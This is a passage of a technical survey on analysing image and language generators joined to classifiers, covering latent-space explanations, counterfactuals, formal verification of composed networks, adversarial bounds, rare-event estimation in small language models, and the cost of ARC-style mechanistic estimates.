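*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) proves that infinitely many generators can produce the same data distribution while mixing the underlying factors differently. Recovering the factors therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data. For example, in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025), Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times on measurements of gene activity. The clusters of cells looked similar each time, but the distances between them in the model's internal coordinates changed significantly.

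Some quantities stay the same under a change of coordinates. Syrota and colleagues measure the distance between two noise points by the length of the shortest path between them, after the generator has turned the path into data. They prove that two models with the same data distribution give the same distances, angles and volumes under certain conditions, mainly that the generators are smooth, cover the same set of outputs and never send two points to the same output. Statements about how far apart two generated pictures are can therefore be meaningful even when statements about the third noise input are not.

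Another approach adds an assumption that singles out one set of coordinates. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) assume that each factor affects a different set of observed variables. If position affects one set of pixels and colour another, rotating the two factors by 45 degrees produces two mixed factors that each affect both sets. Their method searches for the rotation with the fewest nonzero entries in the Jacobian, and they prove that it recovers the original factors, apart from their order and signs.

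The proof also assumes that the effects of different factors never cancel in a fixed combination. The two-number generator violates this condition. Its Jacobian has three nonzero entries both before and after the 45-degree rotation, so counting nonzero entries can't distinguish the original factors from the rotated ones. In a typical image generator, every noise input can probably affect almost every pixel, in which case all the sets are the same and the method has no differences between them to use.

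### Training a generator for the explanation

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues let the classifier help to choose the coordinates. They start with a finished classifier and train a new generator with two groups of independent Gaussian inputs, α and β. The inputs in α should affect the classifier's output, while those in β account for the rest of the variation in the data. Training maximises

I(α; Y) + λ × (similarity between generated and real data),

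where Y is the classifier's output and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The mutual information I(α; Y) is the amount by which knowing α reduces the uncertainty about Y. Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. Here the inputs are independent and nothing else influences them, so it equals a standard measure of causal influence, but O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that this reading depends on their model of how the data arise.

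The first case is simple enough to solve exactly. The data are standard Gaussian in N dimensions, the generator is linear with a little added noise, and the probability of label 1 is a smooth increasing function of a weighted sum a·x. There is one input in α and N − 1 in β. Each input has a column of weights, and all the columns have the same fixed length. For any positive λ, the best generator has its α column pointing along a and all its other columns perpendicular to that column and to one another.

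The proof minimises the uncertainty about the label that remains once α is known. The overall uncertainty about the label is the same for every choice of weights, because the data are symmetric about the decision boundary. For a given α, the label is most predictable when α moves the score a·x as much as possible and β doesn't move it at all. In the two-number example, the same principle would give the 18-degree rotation, which puts the whole score into one noise input.

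In a second case, the classifier gives a high probability only when two perpendicular weighted sums are both positive, and both noise inputs belong to α. The information term pulls the two columns towards the diagonal between the sums, where the output changes most, but matching the data requires the columns to be perpendicular. When λ is small, the generator represents the data inaccurately because this increases its influence on the classifier.

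For images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a variational autoencoder. Their first classifier separated handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy, and the generator had one input in α and seven in β. Changing α opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, which changed the label. Changing the inputs in β altered properties such as stroke thickness and slant, but not the label. Four standard methods that highlight important pixels could not separate the loops from the style, because the same pixels carry both.

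The second classifier sorted pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy. This time α had two inputs and β had four. Replacing either input in α with a random value made the classifier much less accurate, but replacing an input in β made almost no difference. The mutual information was 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of about 1.10 for three categories. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate from this that the two inputs in α are enough to predict the classifier's output at least 95% of the time. That figure applies to generated pictures and, like the mutual information at every training step, is estimated by sampling.

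The method only partly solves the rotation problem. It separates α from β, but rotating the inputs within α changes neither the mutual information nor the distribution of generated data. If α has a single input, only its sign is arbitrary. If it has two, as in the clothing experiment, the objective identifies the pair, but how much credit each input gets depends on details of the training method.

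A clear separation between relevant and irrelevant properties is also weak evidence that the generator is good. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cut the generator's convolutional layers from 64 filters to 8, it still roughly separated the two, but its pictures no longer resembled the training data well. They also acknowledge that their explanations rely on neural networks that are hard to understand, and could give false assurance.

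### Counterfactuals in the noise space

A counterfactual explanation of a picture is a similar picture that the classifier labels differently. For a handwritten 4, it might show what would have to change for the classifier to label it a 9. The obvious way to find one is to follow the classifier's gradient in pixel space until the label changes. This usually produces an adversarial example, in which the change looks like faint random noise to a person.

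Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, follow the gradient in the noise space instead:

1. Find the noise z that the generator turns into the original picture.
2. Move z a small step along the gradient of f(g(z)) for the desired label.
3. Repeat until the classifier is confident enough (99% in the main experiments), then output g(z).

The chain rule explains why this gives a different result. A step along the gradient changes the noise in proportion to Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. The generator then applies J, so the picture changes in proportion to JJᵀ∇f. The generator's stretching is therefore applied twice, so a direction it shrinks by a factor of 10 contributes 100 times less to the change.

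Dombrowski and colleagues mainly used normalizing flows, which have as many noise inputs as pixel values and can be run backwards exactly, so no direction vanishes completely. They prove that if the flow matches the data well, the directions leading away from realistic pictures shrink towards zero as the data concentrate on a thin surface. They tested this on points along a spiral curve in three dimensions. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the curve was 2.34 for steps in the input space and 0.01 for steps in the noise space.

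The method turned images of 4s into 9s by closing the gap at the top, without changing the thickness or angle of the strokes. In photographs of faces, it changed "not blond" to "blond" mainly by altering the hair. In chest X-rays, it brightened the centre, which made the heart look enlarged. Separately trained support vector machines, a simpler type of classifier, gave the new label to these pictures much more often than to adversarial examples. This is good evidence that the pictures contain recognisable features of the new category, but weaker evidence that the original classifier relied on those features, because the generator would suppress any less recognisable change that the classifier responds to.

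Rotating the noise causes less trouble here. It changes J to JRᵀ, and JRᵀRJᵀ = JJᵀ, so a plain gradient step still changes the picture in the same way. But Dombrowski and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each coordinate, so a rotation could change their results. Other rearrangements of the noise affect even plain gradient steps. One example turns each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which preserves the Gaussian distribution but changes JJᵀ.

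Flows need a lot of computing power for large pictures, so Dombrowski and colleagues also tried generative adversarial networks, including one that makes faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. These networks can't be run backwards, so the noise for a given photograph has to be found by a search, which may find only an approximate match. In one example, the reconstruction left out the person's arm. Such errors can make a counterfactual differ from the photograph in ways that have nothing to do with the classifier.

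The most direct successor is *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025). It applies the same gradient step to any off-the-shelf generator with a compact internal code and connects the results to methods that score feature importance. Most newer work uses diffusion models, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as the standard choice. The usual procedure adds enough noise to a photograph to erase some details, then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient steers the result. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) steers large pretrained models this way, working on a compressed version of the image.

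The classifier gives useful gradients only when the picture is clean, but partway through generation the picture is still noisy. According to *FiRe* (2026), estimating the finished picture in one step, a popular shortcut, can make the gradients unstable. *FiRe* instead keeps the noise fixed and uses a model that predicts clean pictures directly.

*CLEAR* (2026) also starts from a partly noised photograph, and it limits which regions of the picture can change. Both choices help to preserve the original, but they move the method further from the composed network. Because the starting point still contains part of a real photograph, the result describes the classifier's behaviour near that photograph, not over the whole range of generated inputs. The limit on regions also rules out some possible explanations before the search begins.

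### Different classifiers with the same explanation

Methods that use only f(g(z)) cannot distinguish between classifiers that agree on every input the generator can produce. For example, the generator could again be g(z) = (z, z), with one classifier that scores 2x₁ and another that scores x₁ + x₂. The first classifier ignores the second pixel and the other uses both pixels, but both composed networks compute 2z, so they have the same gradients and counterfactuals in the noise space.

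Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of a collection of pictures in which every circle is twice as large as every square. A classifier trained on these pictures might learn to use size instead of shape. They expect counterfactuals to reveal this by showing larger squares and smaller circles. But a generator that had learned the collection faithfully would almost never produce a large square. Changing its noise inputs would tend to change shape and size together, so explanations in terms of the noise would look much the same whether the classifier used size or shape.

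A generator trained on pictures with every combination of shape and size could separate shape from size. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that the generator can be trained on any dataset, and that the explanation then describes which aspects of that dataset matter to the classifier. But someone has to suspect the confusion between size and shape before choosing a dataset with every combination. Real photographs also differ from generated ones in ways that detectors can recognise, and an explanation in terms of the noise leaves out any response the classifier has to those differences.

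An explanation in terms of the noise can support a claim like "on pictures from this generator, changing this noise input changes the label". It doesn't show that the noise input corresponds to a single property of the world, or that the classifier would respond to the same property in real pictures.

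## What has happened when a generator and a network were analysed as one?

A claim such as "every picture this generator can produce from this range of noise gets the right label" is precise enough to prove, and formal verification is the field that attempts such proofs. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. A successful proof covers every input in the set, including those nobody has tested.

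For image networks, the set of inputs to check is hard to write down. A few inequalities can describe every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and most verification research uses sets of this kind. Nobody can describe every picture of a runway this way, but with a generator in front of the network, the set can be a range of values for a few noise inputs.

Such a proof also limits how often the composed network fails on random noise. If no noise value in a region leads to a failure, and random noise falls in that region with probability P, then the network fails with probability at most 1 − P. Showing with this method that failures are rarer than one in a million requires a region that contains more than 99.9999% of the noise.

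### A taxiing aircraft

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a network used to steer a small aircraft along a runway. The network receives pictures from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From each picture it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the error in its heading, and a fixed formula turns these two numbers into a steering angle.

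The generator is a generative adversarial network that takes the aircraft's true position and heading, plus two noise inputs. The noise accounts for other variation along the runway, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The combined network therefore has four inputs, compared with 128 for the controller alone. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and were all taken on the same 200-metre stretch of runway.

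Most verifiers need plain layered networks with ReLU units, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network to imitate their original convolutional generator. It has four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 230,000 parameters. The one-pass ImageNet generator with 464 million parameters is about 2,000 times as large. The proof then had four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells.
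2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angles that the composed network can produce, for any state in the cell and any allowed noise.
3. Use the equations of motion to list every cell the aircraft could reach at the next time step.
4. Follow these lists from step to step to find where the aircraft could end up.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway within 10 degrees of the right heading reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The third step overestimates where the aircraft can go, so the result is inconclusive for some cells near the edge. They do not report the running time.

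The proof leaves out part of the noise. Each of the two noise inputs was originally uniform between −1 and 1, but the generator often produced flawed pictures near the ends of this range, so Katz and colleagues cut it to between −0.8 and 0.8. This keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the original noise. The proof is complete if the generator is redefined to use only the narrower range, but then it matters whether it can still produce every picture the camera might take.

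To check this, Katz and colleagues used the verifier to measure the distance from each training image to the closest picture the generator could produce. Cutting the range barely changed these distances. A simple network that they had trained directly as a GAN did much worse on the same check, because it produced only pictures taken between the dashes of the centre line. But the test images came from the same stretch of runway in the same conditions, and they leave other weather and times of day to future work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still describes this construction as the state of the art for controllers that work from images.

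### Paths between two pictures

Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, handled much larger networks, with nearly 100,000 units, by restricting the noise to a line. An encoder network finds one code for a photograph of a face and another for its mirror image. A decoder, acting as the generator, turns the points on the line between the two codes into pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The aim is to prove that a classifier for a property such as baldness gives the same answer for all of these pictures.

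Standard verifiers fail here because they enclose the pictures in a convex set. Any convex set that contains both faces also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, a meaningless double image that the classifier may label in any way.

Mirman and colleagues follow the line through the network. Multiplying by a weight matrix keeps a straight segment straight. A ReLU layer bends the segment wherever a unit's input crosses zero, so their program splits it at those points. This is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. The program therefore replaces each group of short neighbouring pieces with a box, which records only a range for each unit. Boxes take little computation to track, but they include points that are not on the path, so a proof can fail even when the property is true.

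The method also gives guaranteed limits on the probability of the desired label. Each piece carries its share of the noise. At the output, the program adds up the shares of the pieces that lie entirely within the label to get the lower limit, and the shares of all pieces that touch it to get the upper limit. In a worked example, a box with a share of 0.6 lies entirely within the label and a segment with a share of 0.4 crosses the boundary, so the probability is between 0.6 and 1. Because the noise is spread evenly along the segment, the program can also calculate how much of it lies on each side and get a tighter answer.

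This is an estimate of the composed network's average output, deduced from the weights without sampling, which is what ARC wants from a mechanistic estimate. But it covers only a line in the input space, and with two or more Gaussian noise inputs, a random draw has zero probability of landing on any particular line.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also works with segments and uses the generator's Jacobian to choose a direction that produces a particular kind of change. It proves that the combined guarantee is sound only if the verifier is sound and the segment includes every change it is supposed to represent.

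### Fog, brightness and blur

A generator can also start from a real photograph and only alter it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs to imitate changes such as fog, blur and differences in brightness. For a photograph x, the set of altered pictures is

G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) for all noise z of length at most δ,

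where μ and σ are networks that set the typical change for that photograph. Joining G to the classifier turns the problem into proving that the label is right for every z within a distance δ of zero.

Most image generators end with a function such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Earlier work on verifying generators had assumed networks made of straight-line pieces, like those with ReLU units. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues enclose the curve between straight lines and try to prove the property for this looser network. A proof for the looser network also holds for the real one. If the attempt fails, the verifier produces a counterexample, and the program checks it on the real network. If the real network behaves differently, the program tightens the lines near that point and tries again. With this method, they proved more properties than existing verifiers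 could on both datasets. Classifiers trained with the changes taken into account were also certifiably robust to much larger ones.

This kind of generator only has to model fog, which is easier than modelling everything that appears in photographs. But each proof covers only one photograph and its variations, so finding out how often a classifier is robust requires repeating the proof on a sample of photographs and counting the successes. A person can also inspect any genuine counterexample and attribute it to the classifier if it looks like a plausible foggy photograph, or to the generator if it doesn't.

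Composed networks have since become a standard test for verifiers. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark that joins an MNIST classifier to a generator that slants the digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes the work on fog and blur, notes that the classifiers this approach can verify are still smaller than popular designs such as ResNet and DenseNet. It attributes this to the verifiers' limited capacity and recommends that people check both the changes the generator has learned and the counterexamples.

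### A limit that applies to every classifier

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives an upper limit on how far one must move a generated picture before its label changes. The limit holds for every possible classifier and does not depend on the size of the networks.

The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest case, this means that moving the noise by a distance r moves the picture by at most Lr, for some constant L. The noise consists of d independent standard Gaussians. The composed network gives each noise value one label, so it divides the noise space into regions, one for each label, which can have any shape.

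The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. If a set of noise values has probability Φ(a), then adding every point within a distance r of it gives a set with probability at least Φ(a + r). The probability is exactly Φ(a + r) for a set with a single flat boundary, which grows the least.

The bound follows in four steps:

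1. For a label i, take all the noise values that lead to any other label, and write their total probability as Φ(aᵢ).
2. Enlarge this set by r. The added points have a total probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + r) − Φ(aᵢ). They all have label i, and each is within r of a point with a different label.
3. Add up these probabilities for all the labels. The share of noise values within r of a different label is at least Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + r) − Φ(aᵢ)].
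4. Moving the noise by r moves the picture by at most Lr. At least the same share of generated pictures therefore have a differently labelled picture within a distance Lr.

With two equally common labels, each aᵢ is 0 and the bound is 2Φ(r) − 1, which is 68% for r = 1 and 95% for r = 2. With ten equally common labels, the bound is already 89% for r = 1. These distances do not depend on the number of noise inputs, d, but the typical length of the noise vector is about √d. A distance of 2 is therefore 20% of the typical length with 100 noise inputs and 2% with 10,000. If the generator is smooth and has many noise inputs, every classifier must be sensitive to relatively small changes.

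The bound needs so little information about the generator because the inequality holds for sets of every shape. However the generator and classifier fold the regions, no more points can be far from a boundary than the bound allows. Rotating the noise makes no difference either, since it leaves all distances unchanged. But the bound is the same for every classifier with the same label frequencies, so it doesn't show which changes alter the label or how often a particular classifier makes mistakes.

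Fawzi and colleagues also prove a version of the result for real pictures that allows for an imperfect generator. It puts an upper limit on the average distance from a real picture to one with a different label. The generator's error raises this limit only by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move the generated pictures to match the real distribution. This distance can be small even when the total variation distance is close to 1, as long as real and generated pictures differ only faintly.

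To see how loose the bound is, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 noise inputs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The table shows the distance within which a quarter of the pictures change label, as a percentage of the typical length of the noise vector or of the picture. The measured ranges cover three classifiers per dataset.

| Dataset | Kind of change | Bound | Measured |
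|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Noise | 1.6% | 0.61–0.66% |
| SVHN | Picture, to another generated picture | 36% | 3.1–3.3% |
| SVHN | Picture, to any picture | 36% | 0.39–1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 1.6% | 0.25–0.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Picture, to another generated picture | 10% | 0.48–0.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | Picture, to any picture | 10% | 0.02–0.20% |

In the noise space, the bound is between 2 and 7 times the measured distance. For generated pictures it is 11 to 21 times too large, and for arbitrary changes to CIFAR-10 pictures it is up to 500 times too large. Much of the extra looseness comes from L, which describes the directions the generator stretches most, while most directions stretch less. The picture-space figures are also not strictly guaranteed, because Fawzi and colleagues estimated the generator's smoothness from 100 random noise values, using a gradient search that could have missed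 the largest changes.

By the same inequality, if a composed network fails with a probability of one in a billion, or about Φ(−6), enlarging the set of failures by 6 gives a set with a probability of at least Φ(0), or one half. At least half of all noise draws therefore have a failure within a distance of 6. Conversely, if a verifier could prove that more than half of all draws have no failure within 6, the failure probability would have to be below one in a billion. A modest number of random draws would be enough to estimate the share of draws with no failure nearby. But with 100 noise inputs, each proof would have to cover a ball with a radius of more than half the typical length of the noise vector.

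### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton compared estimates of rare events with known answers in language models with one to four layers. As generators, they used eight simple recipes for random text. One recipe strings together hexadecimal characters, others pick common tokens from Python code, English or Spanish, and one fills in a template. Apart from the fixed parts, each token is drawn independently with known probabilities, so no token depends on another.

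The rare event is that the model ranks a particular target token highest as the next token. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose up to 256 targets per recipe with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never see the event. They compared four methods:

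- Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to find which tokens favour the target and makes them more common, treating each position separately.
- Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) does not look for inputs that cause the event. It records the activations just before the output on 65,536 random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4 billion artificial activations, and calculates how many would produce the target. Sorting the parts makes this fast.
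- Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

The table shows the average loss over the eight recipes, where lower is better. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to underestimating by a factor of about 4 or overestimating by a factor of about 11.

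| Model | Best constant guess | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The two importance sampling methods performed best at every model size. Of the two, MHIS did better on the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models responding more to combinations of tokens. QLD treats its two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated, and this seems to limit its accuracy. With many more samples it improved for a while, then levelled off at a worse loss than importance sampling. According to Hilton, ARC went back to simpler networks with random weights partly because importance sampling did better.

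Wu and Hilton suggest replacing their recipes with a separate generative model, which would make this a full test of the composed network. Their methods would need changes first, because ITGIS works only when tokens are independent, and MHIS is much easier to run when they are.

The ranking also depends on how one scores the methods. Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeats the comparison on the same models and recipes with a loss that stays finite at zero. Without the adjustment, the importance sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets.

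That study also introduces a method that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the target's score has a one in ten chance of passing each of nine successive thresholds, given that it passed the one before, the probability of passing them all is one in a billion. The method works with activations near the model's output instead of text, and draws them from a fitted distribution with heavy tails. This distribution replaces the real one, as a Gaussian with matching means and covariances would, and has the same weakness. For the hexadecimal recipe, some estimates were far too low because the fitted distribution's tails did not match those of the real activations.

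When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to estimate too high. For a safety check, overestimating may be less dangerous than underestimating, but QLD's bias comes from a false assumption of independence and could differ in another model.

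### Rare events in text that a model writes

The generator can also be a language model with a fixed prompt. A stream of random numbers picks the tokens, and a second network scores the finished text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate how often the score passes a threshold. Their method starts many responses with equal weights and sorts the unfinished texts into groups every few tokens. It copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the finished texts that pass the threshold. This estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but good groups make individual runs more accurate.

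Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that a model with 33 million parameters would write a toxic story, which was about 1.2 in 100,000. Averaged over 40 runs, the estimates from three versions of their method were within 5% of the reference value, while the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 35%. But individual runs varied by more than the probability itself. The best version, which sorted by the model's internal activations early on and by the score later, was only about 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Sorting by the score alone was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

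Sorting by activations first has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the texts have been generated. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity, which made failures about 6.6 times as common, and reused the same texts. The three versions that sorted by activations first had errors of 1% to 2%. Two methods that had concentrated on texts above the original threshold had errors of about 60%, because they had rarely produced the kinds of text that now counted as failures.

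Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the generator itself. They train a copy of the language model to produce the rare event more often, then use the copy's texts for importance sampling. They tested this on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). When the event was the appearance of a particular token, with a probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the copy. The sampling method of Dorman and colleagues found no instances of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

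The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across events. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, which ordinary sampling could not do with anything like the same compute. But because the estimates come from sampling, they don't identify the structure in the weights that makes an event rare. Yang and colleagues' method also needs a smooth measure of how close the model is to producing the event, to provide a gradient for training. An event that depended on a cryptographic hash would not have such a measure.

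## What does it cost to explain the generator too?

A mechanistic estimate for the composed network has to work through the generator's layers before it reaches the classifier, even if someone only wants to know how often the classifier outputs "cat" and not how the generator draws fur. This makes the advice longer and harder to find, and the estimate slower. Some of the work may also go into details of the generator that the classifier never uses.

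### The length of the advice

The matching sampling principle limits the advice to a constant multiple of the network's parameter count. A composed network includes the parameters of both the generator and the classifier, and for pictures the generator usually has more. The one-pass ImageNet generator has 464 million parameters, while the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million and Swin-Base has about 88 million. With ResNet-50 as the classifier, the generator accounts for 95% of the composed network's parameters, and the limit on the advice is 19 times what it would be for ResNet-50 alone. With Swin-Base, the generator accounts for 84%, and the limit is about 6 times what it would be for Swin-Base alone.

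The advice can be much shorter than the limit. A classifier that measures average brightness depends only on the mean of each pixel value, and a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 pixel values, or 0.04% of the generator's parameter count. But if the advice has to cover the whole generator, its length affects how long training takes. The Alignment Research Center wants to adjust the advice by gradient descent alongside the weights, with an update to the advice taking about as long as an update to the weights. If the advice were 19 times as long, each update would take roughly 19 times as long.

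Shorter advice may also take longer to use. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines every weight, but running it means repeating all of the training. The researcher suggests good advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. A similar program for an image generator would have to contain the training photographs, which usually take up far more space than the weights.

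### A budget for one estimate

Suppose one run of the generator takes as long as 50 runs of the classifier, so one run of the composed network takes as long as 51. Under the matching sampling principle, the estimator may take as long as sampling would on the same network. An estimate as accurate as one from 10,000 samples can therefore take as long as 510,000 classifier runs, up to a constant factor. Someone with 10,000 real photographs can get the same accuracy from 10,000 classifier runs.

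With enough stored photographs, this person could also use all 510,000 runs on real pictures. If 30% of the pictures are labelled "cat", the typical error would fall from about 0.46 percentage points to 0.06. The result would also avoid any error caused by differences between real and generated pictures. For a common output, then, the estimator has to beat sampling on the composed network by a factor of more than 51 to improve on using stored photographs. On random networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the lower part of that range would not be enough.

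The ratio of 50 is invented, but it falls within the range of real ratios. The one-pass generator uses 87 billion operations per picture. ResNet-50 uses about 4 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition, so running the generator once is equivalent to about 10 or 20 classifier runs, depending on whether each pair counts as two operations or one. StyleGAN-XL uses 1,574 billion operations, equivalent to a few hundred classifier runs. A diffusion model that ran an 87-billion-operation network 250 times would use the equivalent of several thousand.

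For rare failures, a factor of this size hardly matters. In ARC's example of three independent conditions, knowing the structure reduces the number of samples needed from 10¹⁸ to about 3 million. If a generator multiplies the compute per sample by 51, the total is equivalent to about 153 million classifier runs, which is still feasible. Sampling from stored photographs instead would require 10¹⁸ of them, which nobody has. The generator's extra compute is therefore a strong objection only where ordinary sampling already works well. For rare failures, the harder requirement is that the generator produce the relevant inputs about as often as they occur in reality.

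Several estimates can share the work of running the generator. Generating 10,000 pictures takes as much compute as 500,000 classifier runs, and testing 100 classifiers on them takes another million runs. That averages 15,000 runs per classifier, compared with 510,000 if each classifier had its own set of pictures. Cumulant propagation could save work similarly by storing the cumulants of the generated pictures and starting each classifier's estimate from them, as long as they include the ones that classifier depends on. ARC's training scheme would benefit less, because it keeps changing the generator in its search for dangerous inputs, and each change makes the stored pictures and cumulants out of date.

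The number of operations is also a poor guide to how hard a generator is to analyse. A generator that uses 50 times as many operations as the classifier might have the same width and 50 times as many layers, or the same number of layers, each about seven times as wide. This is because the number of operations in a layer grows with the square of its width. Sampling needs the same number of samples for both generators.

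Cumulant propagation would do far worse on the deep generator than on the wide one. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error limit for random networks is proportional to (L/n)^K, for L layers of width n. If the method tracks cumulants up to the third order (K = 3), the deep generator raises this limit by a factor of 51³, or about 130,000, because it increases the number of layers from L to 51L. The wide generator only doubles the number of layers, which raises the limit by a factor of at most 8. Trained networks may behave differently, but this is a good reason to prefer a wide generator to a deep one for this purpose.

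### The cost of finding the advice

ARC's older essay *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* explains why finding the advice might take at most a constant multiple of the computation used in training, as the "train and explain" version of the principle requires. Suppose GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, tends to use "happy" and "smile" together, and an explanation of this tendency also fits into 175 billion parameters. If training had found the model by trying weights at random, a random search for the explanation would take no longer, because it would have no more possibilities to try.

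Real training improves the weights gradually, so the argument has to work step by step. Each small change to the weights should require no larger a change to the explanation. ARC considered it plausible that this reasoning extends to gradient descent.

An explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a regularity on the grid may depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC points out that some of these patterns can also be found by simulation. "Gliders", small patterns that travel across the grid, can cause a strong correlation only if they often arise from random starting cells, so a search that simulates as many random cells as the grid contains will come across them too. On this view, the resources needed to find an explanation depend on those needed to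 run the system as well as those needed to create it. This could matter for a diffusion model, which applies the same network hundreds of times and may produce patterns that are hard to see in the weights of a single step.

Neither argument covers joining two finished networks. Both are about one system as it develops, but putting a generator in front of an existing classifier is a single large change. Suppose each network learned about whiskers separately. Their training histories might show where each one represents whiskers, but not how the generator's whiskers affect the classifier's whisker detector, so someone would have to find that connection afterwards. The developers could instead train the classifier on the generator's pictures, so that the connection develops during training, but classifiers trained this way can do very badly on real photographs.

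Using a downloaded generator would avoid the work of training one, but its finished weights may not be enough to explain it. Most cryptographers believe that "indistinguishability obfuscation" is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that no efficient method can learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, the researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) writes, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it. It does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, so how much work this would take for a large generator is unknown.

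### Matolcsi's objection and a reply

In 2025 David Matolcsi criticised ARC's plan for finding explanations, in a series that ARC recommends for objections to its work. In the discussion below the critique, he agreed that with a generator, how often a detector flags a model's outputs becomes a purely mathematical question, but he doubted that this helped much.

Some of Matolcsi's reasons concerned the limits of the approach. ARC's plans need explanations of more than this one kind of statement, he doubted that catastrophe detectors would help much, and no formal statement covers an AI agent that searches the web or talks to people. Another reason concerned pre-training, when a language model learns to predict real text. ARC wants to start building the explanation then, but he did not see what formal statement it could explain.

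His remaining reason was efficiency. A generator learns from real data, and a naive search for the best explanation of an agent's good behaviour on generated inputs would probably waste a lot of resources on why the generator behaves as it does. The agent does not need to understand the deep causes of its inputs, so a developer who spent resources explaining them would be at a disadvantage against one who simply trained an agent.

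A commenter accepted the other points but not this one. The commenter argued that if explaining an AI system while training it adds only a little work, the same should be true of the generator. The developer had to train the generator anyway, so the total work would rise by only a small factor. The commenter granted that this would require explaining a network trained to predict real data, which is also the difficulty with pre-training. Matolcsi agreed that the two problems were not really separate. He thought that using a generator only moves the problem to another network, because some network has to learn from real data and someone has to explain that network's behaviour.

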